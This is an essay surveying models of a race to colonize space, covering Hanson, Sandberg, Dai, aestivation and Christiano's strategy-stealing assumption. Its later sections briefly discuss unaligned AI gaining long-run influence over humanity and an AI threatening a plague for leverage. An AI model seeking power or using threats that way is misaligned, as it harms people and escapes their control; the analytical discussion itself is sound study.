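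In a mailing list message of October 2000, Hanson answered critics who expected settlers to stay behind. He guessed that life does eventually fill every niche, but said this requires some colonists to be inclined to set out and some descendants of those who won the race to be inclined to stop. He expected most settlers behind the first wave to come instead from the original centre, in slower waves that used what the first had ignored. By the arithmetic in his 1998 paper, a second wave at less than 79% of the first one's speed would have reached less than half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49.

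The slow-growing resources that survive the first wave are thus still available to whoever comes next, though nobody chose to save them for later use.

### Life at the edge and behind it

Ten years later, Hanson described the same race without equations in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a book chapter about how colonists might live in a million years. ("Hardscrapple" means tough and without luxuries.) Colonists near the frontier would have the most advanced technology possible but would still live as hard a life as most wild animals or subsistence farmers. They would spend almost nothing on comforts, because a colony that spent more would launch fewer seeds. They would also ignore what happened to an oasis after the seeds had left. Hanson adds that such colonists could still find happiness and nobility in their lives, and that he is neither recommending this future nor warning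 against it.

Frontier colonists would readily accept a risk to one seed, since losses average out along a wide front. They would be more careful about risks that could destroy many seeds together, such as an unknown danger across a whole region. The race would also slow at the edge of the galaxy, because useful oases are rarer beyond it and colonists would stay longer at each stop to build up supplies.

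Most colonists would fall behind through bad luck, even with the best strategy. They would find the best oases already occupied, so they would send more seeds on shorter, slower flights and devote more resources to lookouts and defence. If competition had been intense, they would also prefer a small chance of a very fast flight to a safe, average speed, even if the likely result was a very slow flight, because a colonist who has fallen behind gains little from an average speed.

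The chapter differs most from the 1998 paper in what it predicts for regions far behind the frontier. The earlier model implies that these regions are almost empty, since anyone left there is trying to leave. In 2008 Hanson observed that a lineage could spend a tiny fraction of its resources on settlers who stay put and still keep its place at the front for a long time. Even if only a few oases kept such settlers, the settlers could soon repopulate their neighbourhood. Regions behind the wave would then be "lively and full" instead of dead.

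The first colonists to stay could also repel invaders indefinitely. Hanson assumes that sending seeds takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use up far more than it gained. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis, but they could not capture its resources. The colonists would therefore not need to use up everything at once. What they did with their oases would depend on their own tastes, because the race selects only weakly against leaving a few people behind and hardly affects what those people want.

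In Hanson's model, an unclaimed star goes to the fastest lineage, whereas the owners of a defended star can put off deciding how to use it. But these owners are descended from colonists who won the race for unclaimed stars. A patient lineage that stayed out of the race would hold only what it had settled before the frontier passed and whatever the frontier colonists had left.

A biological model suggests a limit to this inheritance. Perkins, Boettiger and Phillips (2016), in *After the games are over*, simulated fast- and slow-moving types of one species during an expansion and long after it. If speed carried no disadvantage in breeding, survival or competition, the fast type remained more common than at the start. If it did, the fast type declined rapidly at every location once the front had passed. Frontier habits might likewise disappear from the interior of a colonized region if they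 were a handicap there. However, the simulated types mix freely, whereas slow colonists could not displace fast ones from oases that the fast ones had already settled and could easily defend.

Hanson estimated that his package of assumptions had at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years. That is a bold claim about such a distant date, but it allows up to a 95% chance that the package applies well to fewer than 5% of them.

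### Hanson and Wei Dai on untouched interiors

Hanson first announced the paper on the mailing list on 17 March 1998, which soon led to an exchange with Wei Dai about property rights. Dai thought that colonists in the same area might enforce these rights among themselves, and that everyone could shun and attack the descendants of those who broke the rules. If large stretches of the frontier shared an ancestry, violations might occur only at the borders between them.

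Hanson was sceptical in his reply of 23 March, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, because he thought property rights could change the outcome only by slowing colonization. Anyone who slipped ahead would then outpace the people enforcing the rules, and the resources needed to catch such a "sooner" would grow roughly exponentially with the lead. ("Sooners" were settlers who entered the Oklahoma territory before the official start of the 1889 land rush.) By the time a force arrived, the offender's seeds would have been in flight for years. A lineage that stayed ahead of the law-abiding colonists might not care what they thought of it. Shared ancestry might make rights easier to enforce within a region, but colonists in each region would still fear falling behind neighbouring regions.

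Dai (1998), replying three days later, asked whether that fear would matter only at the borders. Each region would concentrate its resources there, and the wave might leave the interiors relatively untouched, which he suggested could explain why astronomers see no sign of colonization. Hanson answered the next day that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that someone would have to work out a model to find out. His own explanation for the lack of visible colonization was that colonists might have come and not stayed.

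Neither of them produced such a model in the exchange, so the question remained open. Dai's proposal does identify a real gap, because Hanson's equations treat colonists as independent and cannot represent a region that acts as a unit. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* partly fills this gap by suggesting that intense competition might favour "threads" of cooperating colonists, who would keep outsiders away from their path and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads would waste less, but they would still be racing, and the better ones would gradually take over more of the front.

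Dai's untouched interiors would also need guards. *The Great Filter* argues that space is so large that protecting nature reserves from poachers would take substantial resources, and that groups that used more of what they had would gain an advantage over those that left it alone. If a region could patrol its interior with few resources, it could leave the stars there unused and still control them. Otherwise, the first seed to get past the border could claim them.

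### Which assumptions does the race need?

Hanson's model assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so colonists race to reach each one first. Dai pointed out that if colonists could divide up the stars before leaving home and make the division last, each owner could develop a share at any speed. Hanson agreed that behaviour would then depend on what the owners valued, and said that he did not know how to predict that. His case against enforcement is strongest for offenders who are already ahead. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about predatory probes. Predators that start behind an expanding front, fly no faster and also have to stop and reproduce cannot overtake the front in every direction. The argument is weaker against guards who are already waiting at the oases, but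 sending guards to every star would itself be a form of colonization.

Selection can favour faster lineages only if lineages differ in speed. The expansion would be slow if every colonist wanted it to be and prevented neighbours and descendants from changing their minds. New variation might also be rare among machines. Wiley argues that engineers could make copying errors negligible, for instance by adding a check that disables any faulty copy. He notes that filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, whereas a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. Hanson conceded in April 1998 that it was unclear how much mutation there would be. But accurate copying does not stop a race among lineages that already differed when they left home, and it helps a fast lineage stay fast. Hanson thinks that one or two groups determined to win would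 be enough, given enough generations.

Selection for speed requires colonists at the frontier to pass on the traits that got them there. Ochocki and Miller broke this link when they shuffled the positions of their beetles, without removing variation in the traits. Random changes in colonists' values each generation would also break it, because the children of the fastest colonists would be no faster than anyone else's.

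The model requires many generations of colonization. A lineage that is 1% faster needs 100 generations to get one full flight ahead of its rivals, which takes nearly 18,000 years with the figures in the table. Until then, luck with landings and launch dates could easily hide the difference. The model would therefore fail if waves from separate origins met early. It would also fail if a single seed could reliably cross a very large distance, because colonists could then reach most of their destinations in one generation, and the founders' values would determine what happened there. Hanson rules this out in 2008 by assuming that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years without stopping.

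*Fixed technology.* While technology is improving, later ships can overtake earlier ones. A ship that leaves today at 5% of the speed of light will be 100 light-years away after 2,000 years. A ship that leaves 1,000 years later at 10% of the speed of light will catch up with it at that point. People can therefore gain by staying at home and building up their knowledge, and a rich centre can overrun colonists who have broken an agreement. Hanson expects the centre to lose this power as its growth slows, so any attempt at coordination has limited time to succeed.

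Hanson assumes that neighbouring oases gain little from working together, so a large interior gets no productivity advantage from its size. In recent centuries, by contrast, people living far behind a frontier have often outcompeted those on it, because large economies are more productive. If oases gained a lot from working together, a patient and populous region might be able to build faster seeds than the pioneers could, and its members could rejoin the race whenever they wanted.

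Many of the paper's other assumptions affect only its detailed results. Hanson first treats all oases as identical, then shows that most of the results still hold when oases differ. He also assumes that colonists care only about averages and not about risk. This assumption fails in the special case where mortality is exactly constant, because a seed behind the frontier would then always do better by flying on than by landing in a crowded area, and no seed would ever land. Hanson calls this result nonsensical and takes it as a sign that risk must matter in that case. The basic argument about the frontier doesn't depend on the assumption, since a lineage with a higher average speed pulls ahead whatever its members think about risk.

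The weakest assumption is probably that variation exists at the start, because a civilization might settle or suppress its disagreements before anyone could leave. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* allows that perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilizations ever produce a sustained, rapid expansion, but argues that these few would have a vastly disproportionate effect on the universe. That reply supports predictions about most of the colonized universe, but it gives much less reason to expect a race among the descendants of any particular civilization, including humanity's.

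## How much would a race for space consume?

Hanson's model shows why colonists at a frontier would hurry, but Hanson never estimated how much of the galaxy they would use up. The share could be tiny if they can use only starlight. A star like the sun shines for about ten billion years, so settlers who move on within 10,000 years would use about a millionth of its light. If they can turn the whole star into rocket fuel, they may leave nothing.

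The share of resources that a race for space consumes matters to anyone who hopes to keep options open. If the race used up a millionth of all resources, it would settle who owns the stars, but the owners could still take as long as they liked to decide how to use them. A race that used up half would destroy that half before anyone had decided what to do with it.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) described how one solar system could send machines to every galaxy within reach. Automated factories would take the planet Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. The collectors would power electromagnetic launchers, which would fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from local materials, and a rocket to slow down on arrival.

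The expansion of the universe limits how far a probe can get, so faster probes can reach more galaxies:

| Speed | Rocket for slowing down | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50c | fission | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 0.80c | fusion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 0.99c | antimatter | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The antimatter probes need less energy than the fusion probes because they weigh 5 kg each instead of 15 tonnes. Six hours is less than a ten-trillionth of the sun's lifetime. With a 500-tonne replicator in place of the 30-gram one, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years of the sun's output, still only about a millionth of its lifetime.

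The fastest probes need spares because a collision with a speck of dust could destroy them. Armstrong and Sandberg use the same kind of exponential formula as Hanson and estimate that about one in 31 probes would survive the longest flights. Those flights are about 3.4 times as long as the distance a typical probe would survive, compared with 13.8 times in the earlier example of Hanson's race.

Apart from the dust, a distant galaxy is about as easy to reach as a near one, since the probe coasts for longer. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore expect two or three stages to be enough to settle every reachable star. That would be too few stages for Hanson's selection for speed to have much effect.

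The 30-gram replicator is a guess based partly on acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into large solar-powered structures. Dust inside the Milky Way might also rule out launching directly from the sun, in which case the project would need a few staging points outside the galaxy. But the project would use so few resources that it could use a million times more and still not use much. More importantly, the plan doesn't account for competitors, and beating a rival to a galaxy may take far more resources than reaching it.

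### The price of speed

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out what extra speed costs. Suppose that a group sets aside a mass *R* for its launches. It builds probes from a fraction *f* of this mass and converts the rest into energy without losses, which yields (1 − *f*)*Rc*². The kinetic energy of the probes is (γ − 1)*fRc*², where γ is the factor by which time slows down on board, 1 ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/*f*, and so

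*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

| Share of the launch mass burnt for energy | Speed of the probes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.600c |
| 40% | 0.800c |
| 90% | 0.995c |
| 99% | 0.99995c |

Consuming 99% of the mass instead of 90% leaves a tenth as much for the probes themselves and makes them only 0.5% faster. Over a billion light-years, though, they would arrive about five million years earlier. Whether anyone would give up that much mass for the extra speed depends on what they would gain by arriving earlier.

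Dust makes high speeds dangerous. At 0.87c, a grain weighing 2.5 micrograms hits with the energy of about 50 kg of TNT. Sandberg assumes that a probe cannot survive an impact with more energy than the chemical bonds holding it together. Under that assumption, even a probe made of diamond would have to weigh at least 3.4 kg to survive this impact, and faster probes would have to be heavier.

Interstellar gas is a second hazard, because at these speeds it strikes the probe as a beam of protons. The beam carries about 46 kilowatts per square metre at 0.87c and about 150 at 0.94c. The lower figure is more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cubic probe would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a thin rod pointing forwards could go up to about 0.99995c.

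These limits cap the resources a group can usefully put into speed. Sandberg calculates that the mass-energy of one solar system could launch about 540 billion tonnes of probes at 0.96c towards each of the 10^15 stars in a supercluster of galaxies. A group that wanted more energy could gather it from a sphere of nearby stars, and doubling its radius would give the group eight times as much. Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with what settlers could reach.

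### Two groups leaving the same star

Sandberg also considered two groups that start from the same place and compete for the same destinations. He gives an exact rule for when a later but faster ship overtakes an earlier one. For a distance *L*, a delay of *d* years is worthwhile if

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*,

where *v*₁ is the speed available now and *v*₂ the speed available after the delay. A flight of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light takes about a billion years, so raising the speed by one part in a billion saves about a year. Waiting one year therefore pays if it makes the ships faster by more than that. For a flight of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the improvement would have to exceed one part in 100,000.

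While rivals' technology is improving this fast, they could use the wait for something like the long reflection without losing anything further. The reason to wait disappears once another year of research no longer adds enough speed to make up for the delay.

If both groups wait that long and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places and uses its extra energy to make them slightly faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets and send very fast probes there, but the richer group would see this and do the same, leaving some of its other targets for later.

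Secrecy changes the result because the poorer group, knowing that it will lose an open race between mature technologies, gains by launching early and hiding the launch. It can also choose its targets at random, so that the richer group does not know which ones to defend. The speed limit also helps the poorer group, because once both groups' probes are as fast as physics allows, extra energy no longer guarantees an earlier arrival. Each group may then send probes that will probably fail, hoping that a few get through.

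A group that collects fuel first can also overtake one that launches early. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at once towards a destination 200 light-years away. It travels at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. If its rival also launched at once, it would reach only 0.55c and arrive after 361 years. If the rival instead spreads to nearby stars and pools their resources before launching, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

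The first group made a mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby stars itself and launched from there. The example also leaves out the time needed to turn a new star system into fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated this at about 40 years, which would probably cancel the rival's 26-year lead. Over distances of millions of light-years, 40 years would hardly matter, and gathering first would be clearly better.

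Sandberg assumes throughout that nobody can take a claimed system by force, because the owner could destroy its resources before an invader got any use out of them. As with Hanson's defended oases, the owner could then postpone deciding what the system is for. But Sandberg also warns that bad ground rules at the start could lead to great waste, because groups that have spread far apart can no longer enforce agreements on each other.

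### Fuel collected in flight

*Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post that builds on Armstrong and Sandberg's work, reaches a much darker conclusion. Its author thinks that a probe coasting for millions of years wastes time it could use to collect matter and copy itself, so that a whole fleet arrives across a galaxy at once. A conventional probe that set out 10,000 years earlier could settle only part of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide before the fleet reached the rest.

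The waste comes from momentum. Matter in space is almost at rest, so a fast probe must accelerate it to the probe's own speed before using it, which requires throwing other matter backwards. Latecomers would find that backward-moving matter hard to use. The faster the leaders go, the more matter they must throw away, and the author fears they would burn a large share of the reachable universe, perhaps most of it, as rocket fuel.

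Readers objected in the comments that collecting the matter would slow the probe down. One pointed out that going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes a great deal of energy for very little gain. The faster probe has about 3.5 times the kinetic energy, and it loses its advantage if detours to refuel make its route 1% longer. The author replied that probes might stop rarely enough to average more than 0.9c, or run on the dust and dark matter directly in their path.

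The post has no calculation of how much fuel a probe could gather this way, and the author was unsure whether the exhaust would remain usable. It describes how a race could be very wasteful, but gives little reason to think the method would work.

### Half a galaxy to win the next

Wei Dai, who had discussed the frontier with Hanson in 1998, returned to the subject in 2026 with a small model that sets the details of spacecraft aside. Two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much of its own half to burn in the attempt, and receives a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its effort. If A burns *a* and B burns *b*, A ends up with

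(0.5 − *a*) + *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

A should keep burning as long as burning a little more wins more than it uses up. The extra share won per unit burnt is *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)², so A should stop when this falls to 1. The players are identical, so in equilibrium *a* = *b*, and the condition becomes 1 ÷ (4*a*) = 1. Each player burns 0.25 galaxies, which is half of what it owned. They then divide the second galaxy equally, as they would have done if neither had burnt anything, and each finishes with 0.75 galaxies instead of 1.

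More rivals make it worse. Suppose that *n* equal players share the first galaxy, so that each owns 1/*n* of it. The same calculation gives an effort of (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*² for each, or a fraction

(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

of what it owns. Three rivals burn 67% of their holdings and ten burn 90%. As the number grows, their total effort approaches one galaxy, which is all that the prize is worth. Gordon's open fishery loses its surplus in the same way.

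The second galaxy survives untouched in this model. Ten rivals lose 90% of what they started with but 45% of the two galaxies together.

### Does more effort win more?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was arguing with Dai, thought that even rivals who could not negotiate would burn only a small fraction of their resources. In his view, a group could send a huge number of probes at nearly the maximum speed using very few resources, and burning more would not win it a larger share. He said he was not very confident and had not looked into the question seriously.

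Dai's formula can represent this view if each player's effort is raised to a power *r*, so that A's share is *a*^*r* ÷ (*a*^*r* + *b*^*r*). Doubling one side's effort doubles the ratio of its share to the other side's when *r* = 1, but raises that ratio by only 7% when *r* = 0.1. If *n* rivals are equal, they consume a fraction *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* of their holdings, so lowering *r* from 1 to 0.1 cuts the loss from 50% to 5% for two rivals and from 90% to 9% for ten. At *r* = 2, two rivals would consume everything they had.

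Nobody has measured the exponent *r*, and Sandberg's analysis suggests that it would change during a race. While ships can still go faster and plans are visible, a slightly richer group takes every target, so a little extra effort can decide the outcome. Once probes reach the speed limit, putting more energy into each one gains nothing. Dai accepted that extra speed eventually becomes pointless, but answered that a group could still send more colony ships, or warships to escort them. Sandberg also allows for this, describing surplus probes as "lottery tickets" whose odds depend on the ratio of the two groups' resources, which is equivalent to an *r* of 1.

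The loss also depends on how large the prize is compared with what the rivals already own. If the two owners of one galaxy were competing for a thousand others in a single round, they would burn their whole galaxy at an exponent of 1, but that would be only 0.1% of the total. This is close to Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, where one solar system launches probes at everything.

Dai questioned whether probes could cross such distances. Suppose ships can compete effectively only within about ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies. The 4.13 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's table would fill a sphere with a radius of about 1,000 times that average distance, so settlers would need roughly 100 stages to reach the edge. In the later stages, each new layer of galaxies would be hardly larger than the last. The rivals in each layer would then be in much the same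 position as Dai's two players, and might burn about half of what they held before moving on.

Settlers would also need a way to turn matter into energy quickly. Stars release their light over billions of years. Dai suggested that settlers might instead feed matter to small black holes, which would convert it directly into energy by radiating their mass away.

A race would therefore be very wasteful only if extra effort keeps winning territory, settlement takes many stages, and settlers can burn a star's mass quickly. If any of these is false, the loss is probably small. That favours Greenblatt's guess, but only weakly, because nobody knows enough about the technology to rule out any of the three conditions. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* also describes a free-for-all in which settlers burn resources to accelerate ever more probes, and calls the extent of the waste "pretty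 unclear".

### The cost of using resources too early

A race could also destroy value by making people use resources too early. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argued in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should settle its territory and then wait for more than a trillion years. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season, and offered it as a reason astronomers see no aliens.

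The argument relies on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is a physical constant. Computers can in theory avoid most erasures, but not those needed to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will cool as the universe expands, reaching a minimum of about 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees in 1.4 trillion years. The same amount of energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today.

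Sandberg and colleagues expect the real gain to be lower, because a working civilization gives off heat. At the temperature they consider more realistic, a hundred-millionth of a degree, the gain would be a factor of about 270 million. Even this would far exceed the losses in Dai's contest, where rivals who use up 90% of their resources reduce what they have by a factor of ten.

The owner would lose little by waiting. By the paper's estimate, an average star loses less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its whole life, so the owner would not need to put the stars out. But the paper assumes that each civilization has solved its internal coordination problems and can hold its territory against others. The sleeping civilizations it describes expand first and postpone only the use of the resources they hold. A civilization that stayed at home to wait would risk losing the rest of space to one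 that expanded.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, rejected the physics behind that hypothesis. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the disorder must go into the background radiation. A civilization could put it into its own matter instead. If it has a hot object and a cold one, an engine running between them can power the erasures and move the disorder into the cold object until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two objects are from equilibrium at the start, not on the temperature of space, so it can erase as many today as in a trillion years.

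Waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. From then on, it can gain only from the temperature difference between itself and the cooling sky. If it used this difference in small steps as it appeared, it would get almost nothing, because halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each. If it waited until the sky had stopped cooling, it would get the full benefit that Sandberg and colleagues described.

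The rebuttal is convincing for the present universe, which is full of hot stars and cold matter. It implies that waiting brings no reward but also no penalty, so an owner can begin today or postpone the choice. An owner does lose the later benefit by releasing heat into open space while space is still warm. Racers who fire exhaust and radiation out of their territory would probably do this, so some of the loss that Sandberg and colleagues feared could still occur.

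Bennett and colleagues also conclude that even matter that has reached equilibrium is useful, because a civilization can build an insulated container from it and trap some of the background radiation inside. As the universe cools, the trapped radiation and the rest of the civilization's matter end up at different temperatures, so an engine can run between the two. This gives a civilization another reason to race for territory, including cold and inert matter that would otherwise have no value as a source of energy.

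## Can those who postpone their choices keep pace with those who do not?

The owner of a star may have billions of years to decide what to do with it, but has to win it first. If undecided people gather resources more slowly than people who already know what they want, the undecided will have little left to decide about. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) suggested that they could keep up because most ways of gaining resources work equally well for any purpose. Someone who hopes to found a hospital and someone who hopes to buy a yacht can both start by getting rich in the same way.

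Christiano was concerned with unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the assumption holds, humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to serve human purposes in the end, even though they do not yet know what those purposes are.

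### Ninety-nine copies of one rival

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017), she studied games in which players divide a fixed prize, so that their shares always add up to one. The games are also symmetric, which means that two players who swapped actions would swap shares. ("Strategy stealing" is an older term from the mathematics of board games. It describes a proof that the second player cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could use it instead.)

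If the humans split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's, and each group chooses its actions in the same way as the AI does, then all hundred groups are in the same position. Each can expect a hundredth of the prize, so the humans together can expect 99 hundredths. In general, a coalition with at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of the players, where *k* is a whole number, can secure at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of the prize on average. Each group needs to keep secrets only among as many people as the rival does, so the coalition can do without a single secret plan shared by all its members, which a small rival could easily discover by spying.

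The guarantee is weaker for narrow majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can make only one full copy of a rival with 40%, so the theorem guarantees it only half the prize. A reader of Taylor's post found games in which such a coalition can do no better. In a simple example, five players each pick red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour share the whole prize. Two of them agree to pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, the pair's red player takes everything. If the three split between the colours, one of them shares the prize with one of the pair, so the three get half at most.

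Minorities have no such protection. In another of Taylor's examples, players choose among a huge number of options, and those who pick the most popular one share the prize. A majority can take nearly all of it by secretly agreeing on a random option. The assumption therefore offers most to undecided people who start out numerous. They must also know what their rivals are doing and be able to copy it. Taylor points out that the best action in practice depends on circumstances such as location. People without oil under their land cannot copy a neighbour who drills for it. She did not know of a general way to translate one agent's strategy into another agent's position.

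### Competing now and deciding later

If the assumption is roughly right, an agent can postpone its final choices without falling behind. Christiano has since described how this might work for two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the future and want time to think. They could agree to stop competing until they have finished, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, because any development could give one of them an advantage. He suggests that they instead keep competing through AI systems, which earn money for them and protect them while they think at their own pace. They can tell the systems later what to do with the proceeds.

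Christiano thinks the pace of settlement has little effect on the total resources available, because people's present decisions speed it up or delay it only by decades. He thinks the important question is whose preferences end up with the most influence.

Some options would still expire while Alice and Bob were thinking. At the start, neither knows who will end up more powerful, so both would gain from promising that the winner will treat the loser well. If the competition moves faster than their conversation, they will know who is winning before they reach an agreement, and the winner will have much less reason to make that promise. They could hurry to sign an agreement, but then they would be negotiating before they had done the thinking they wanted to do first.

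Separating thought from competition also removes a check on bad thinking. A community that reasons badly usually falls behind others, but if AI systems protected its wealth, it could stay rich whatever it concluded. Christiano finds this worrying but favours the separation on balance.

### One part in a trillion

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to Hanson's race. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies, and only then start using resources for what they valued.

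The Eudaimonians' probes would need some extra instructions, but any self-replicating probe must already carry an enormous amount of data for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman guessed that the instructions might add one part in a billion to the data and slow the probe by only one part in a trillion, since data storage would be a small part of its mass. By his estimate, the Eudaimonians would arrive about four days after the Locusts on a journey of ten billion years, and chance events such as collisions would matter far more than that delay.

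A civilization could launch its probes before deciding on their final goal. Shulman noted that the probes could carry a command to obey further orders, which would travel behind the frontier.

Even a tiny handicap would decide an endless race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind. But probes can reach only the nearest few billion light-years, so selection can act only over a limited distance. Like Wiley, Shulman expected error-checking to keep the probes' goals intact on the journey.

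The Eudaimonians would have to use up some resources for speed, as long as doing so increased the total they could eventually use. They would stop as the universe filled up and fewer places were left to claim.

Hanson largely agreed in a comment on Shulman's post. He wrote that a group that controlled much of the initial frontier could control much of what remained unburnt if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else and used its oases only once they were too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human. That is a good answer for the probes, but people would still have to agree on the program and not change it later.

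Another commenter doubted that the goals would stay fixed, since a mutant probe that dropped its instructions might do slightly better at the front. The commenter also wondered why anyone would pay to launch probes that would create happiness far away and billions of years later. Shulman replied that launching would require mobilizing huge resources, and that people would find it easier to rally around something they valued than around pure replication.

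The commenter's doubt about defence was more serious. If owners cannot protect their oases with a small share of their resources, they may have to put everything into weapons. Shulman thought that the great distances between stars would help them, but conceded that the need for defence could interfere with very long-term plans, such as drawing energy from a star system over trillions of years. Owners could at least use their resources quickly, he wrote. They would then get something of value from them but lose the chance to wait.

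### Rivals with no regrets

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two worries about competition that people often conflate. One is a negative-sum race, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. In an arms race, for example, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. Agreements are hard to reach and enforce, but every participant has a reason to want one.

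Some values may also put their holders at a disadvantage even if competition wastes nothing. Agreements help much less with this problem, because the party with the advantage has no reason to give it up.

Carlsmith's main example is locust-like values, under which growth and resource use are ends in themselves. Someone who wants to build a good society could bargain with an AI that wants only to make paperclips, because both want resources as a means to something else and would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent with locust-like values loses nothing it cares about by burning the galaxy, so appeals to shared interests and examples of restraint will not influence it.

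Dai's contest for a second galaxy shows the difference. Two ordinary players each burn half of what they own and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If one of them is replaced by a locust that burns everything it has, the ordinary player's best reply is to burn about 0.21 galaxies. It then finishes with 0.59, and the locust takes 71% of the second galaxy. If the ordinary player copied the locust, it would win half of the second galaxy but finish with only 0.5. If the locust then burns its winnings in a contest for a third galaxy, and the ordinary player again plans only one contest ahead, the locust takes 84% of the third galaxy.

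Shulman's Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts as long as burning more resources wins more than it uses up. Carlsmith worries about burning beyond that point. How much it matters depends on whether extra effort keeps winning territory, which nobody knows, and on whether owners have a defensive advantage, meaning that holding something takes far fewer resources than seizing it. One commenter on the talk put the probability of a defensive advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value on average. But according to another comment, the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they could not dodge.

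Carlsmith concedes that he is choosing the rival to suit his argument. It would be very surprising if the strategy-stealing assumption held against every possible set of values, but people with good values only have to compete with the rivals that actually arise. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition from locust-like agents, despite the dangers of giving anyone that power.

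### Openings for a rival

Those who postpone their choices may be unable to use a competitor's strategy. Christiano lists eleven ways in which his assumption could fail, and considers the failure of AI alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AI systems but cannot choose the systems' goals, then building one is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share its goals. Carlsmith asks which obstacles would remain if engineers had solved this problem. Even then, an agent that refuses to lie or steal cannot copy one that does both, and an agent that wants to avoid suffering cannot freely expand by a method that causes a great deal of it.

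Having people to protect can be a disadvantage. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and the humans have no equivalent threat to make in return. Undecided people are also exposed to persuasion. If an AI system has instructions to do whatever its owner eventually wants, a rival can change the owner's mind instead of defeating the system. Christiano notes that the owner could avoid manipulation by talking to others only under strict controls, but people may not be willing to live like that. Such controls would also hinder reflection, since people learn much of what they know about values from each other.

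*Spending on the present.* Suppose the AI with 1% of resources devotes all of them to long-run influence, while the humans devote a tenth of theirs and live on the rest. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the total effort (1/10.9). Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that the majority might win back, for instance by taxing savers.

Agents that can write down exactly what they want can merge their goals into an explicit compromise and act as one. People who have not made up their minds lack goals definite enough to merge this way. Christiano thinks they can cooperate in other ways, such as pooling their resources and dividing the proceeds equally, or holding a lottery for control after giving everyone time to become wiser. But these arrangements work best among people who already trust each other.

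Carlsmith's list also includes agents that win because they are less reflective or less cautious, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Suppose the fastest way to settle space causes immense suffering among the machines that do the work. A careful group investigates before it starts. A careless group leaves at once without checking, though it would be just as horrified by the suffering if it thought about it. The two groups have the same values, so the careful group falls behind only because it spends time investigating.

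Carelessness is a more widespread threat than locust-like values because it requires no unusual motive and nearly everyone is careless about something. It is also easier to correct. The careless group would have a reason to slow down if someone convinced it that the machines might suffer, but a group with locust-like values would not care.

### The player who surrenders

Threats are especially hard to copy. Christiano imagines a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The small group might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, a threat the large group cannot credibly make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same asymmetry between human groups. A group that represents and values many lives cannot credibly threaten to end them, so technologies that make extortion easier would help reckless and callous groups gain power.

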